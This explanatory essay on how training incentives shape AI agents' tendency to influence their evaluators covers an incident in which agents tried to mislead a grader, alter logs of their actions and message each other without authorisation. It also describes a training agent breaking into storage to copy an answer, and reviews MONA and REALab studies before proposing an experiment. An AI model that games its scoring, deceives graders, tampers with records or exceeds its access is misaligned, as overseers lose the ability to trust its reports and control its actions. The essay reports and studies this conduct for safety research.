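The agents feared a check that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the answer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. OpenAI says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". No reward in the test can explain the behaviour, because the agents were responding to a mistaken idea of how they would be scored. A design that protects the feedback might not discourage such a model if the model wrongly concludes that it can influence the result.

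However, training had rewarded cheating before the incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, cheating and attempts to get round restrictions became more common during training that contributed to the main model involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI says such reinforcement may have contributed to the July incident.

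That example involves stealing an answer, whereas the agents in July also tried to mislead a grader. If it is typical of what training rewarded, the model learned a general willingness to cheat and then cheated in a different way. But OpenAI's evidence is a correlation across training runs, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it.

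The agents' cooperation may be another kind of carry-over. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents using an approved tool. It believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from this training, because it found rare cases in which agents without the tool communicated by other means. Unauthorized communication then increased during a training run, so later reinforcement may have strengthened it.

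"Scoring well" may also be too simple a description of what the agents had learned. METR found that some of them risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would show other agents how the scorer worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to volunteer, though some of the volunteers had already concluded that the scorer would reject them.

### Why less reward should still mean less influence

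The training incentive still matters. In the experiments with language models, the misbehaviour spread from cheating that training had rewarded or demonstrated. The model trained only to be helpful didn't edit its reward, and in the 2025 study, preventing the cheating also prevented its wider effects. A developer who protects the feedback throughout training removes one of the main known sources of the problem.

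Training without an incentive to influence evaluators can also discourage influence, since influence takes effort. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained with MONA has no reason to learn strategies its evaluator can't follow, because those strategies earn no extra approval and probably have drawbacks. Their results fit this argument, as language models trained with MONA tried multi-step hacks during training but did not settle on them, and an agent that at first always blocked the camera stopped doing so. In REALab, the better of the two decoupled agents tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as an agent whose reward was secure.

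The Hugging Face incident offers another hint. The agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this reasoning. METR suggests that the agents may have known this, or may have learned from training not to worry about scorers reading it. If so, training had put little pressure on them to disguise it. METR also says they may simply have got the idea from the benchmark's paper.

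The MONA and REALab experiments share the weakness that researchers tested each agent only on the task it had trained on. An agent that learned to leave the camera alone in one grid, for example, was not tested in another grid where blocking the camera would have increased its reward. The REALab agents also learned their task from scratch, whereas a commercial language model has trained on text about cheating and usually on many tasks with imperfect scoring.

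The same model can behave very differently in different settings. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it means that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

### An experiment that would test it

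Researchers could measure how much carry-over matters by training copies of one model on different mixtures of protected and unprotected feedback. They could use two types of task, such as shopping advice and programming, and prepare both kinds of feedback for each. The protected feedback would use whichever protected design suits the task, and the unprotected feedback would come from an evaluator the model could influence.

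| Model | Feedback on shopping advice | Feedback on programming |
|---|---|---|
| A | Protected | Protected |
| B | Protected | Open to influence |
| C | Open to influence | Open to influence |
| D | Open to influence, then protected | Open to influence, then protected |

After training, the researchers would give all four models a new type of task, such as writing research summaries for a reviewer who can't easily check them. Misleading the reviewer would raise the score, but the researchers would not train on these scores. They would also test each model on shopping advice with an evaluator it can now influence.

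If B misled shoppers more often than A, the difference would have come from B's programming training, since both had protected feedback on shopping advice. D would show whether later protected feedback removes a habit that earlier training rewarded. If A misled evaluators about as often as C, the behaviour would probably come from the original model or from something that both kinds of feedback reward. B may be the most realistic case, because protected designs can reduce performance and developers are likely to use them only where they see a particular danger.

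The models would need to be about equally capable, or one might influence its feedback less often only because it is less able to. The researchers should also vary what they tell the models about the scoring while keeping the real scoring the same. The agents in the Hugging Face incident acted on a false belief about their scorer, and an experiment that changed only the real scoring could miss that kind of behaviour.

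The number of trials would also matter. If a model influenced its evaluator as rarely as the 2024 model edited its reward, a run of 1,000 trials would contain no cases about a quarter of the time. The researchers would need roughly 2,200 trials without a case to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than the 2024 model's.
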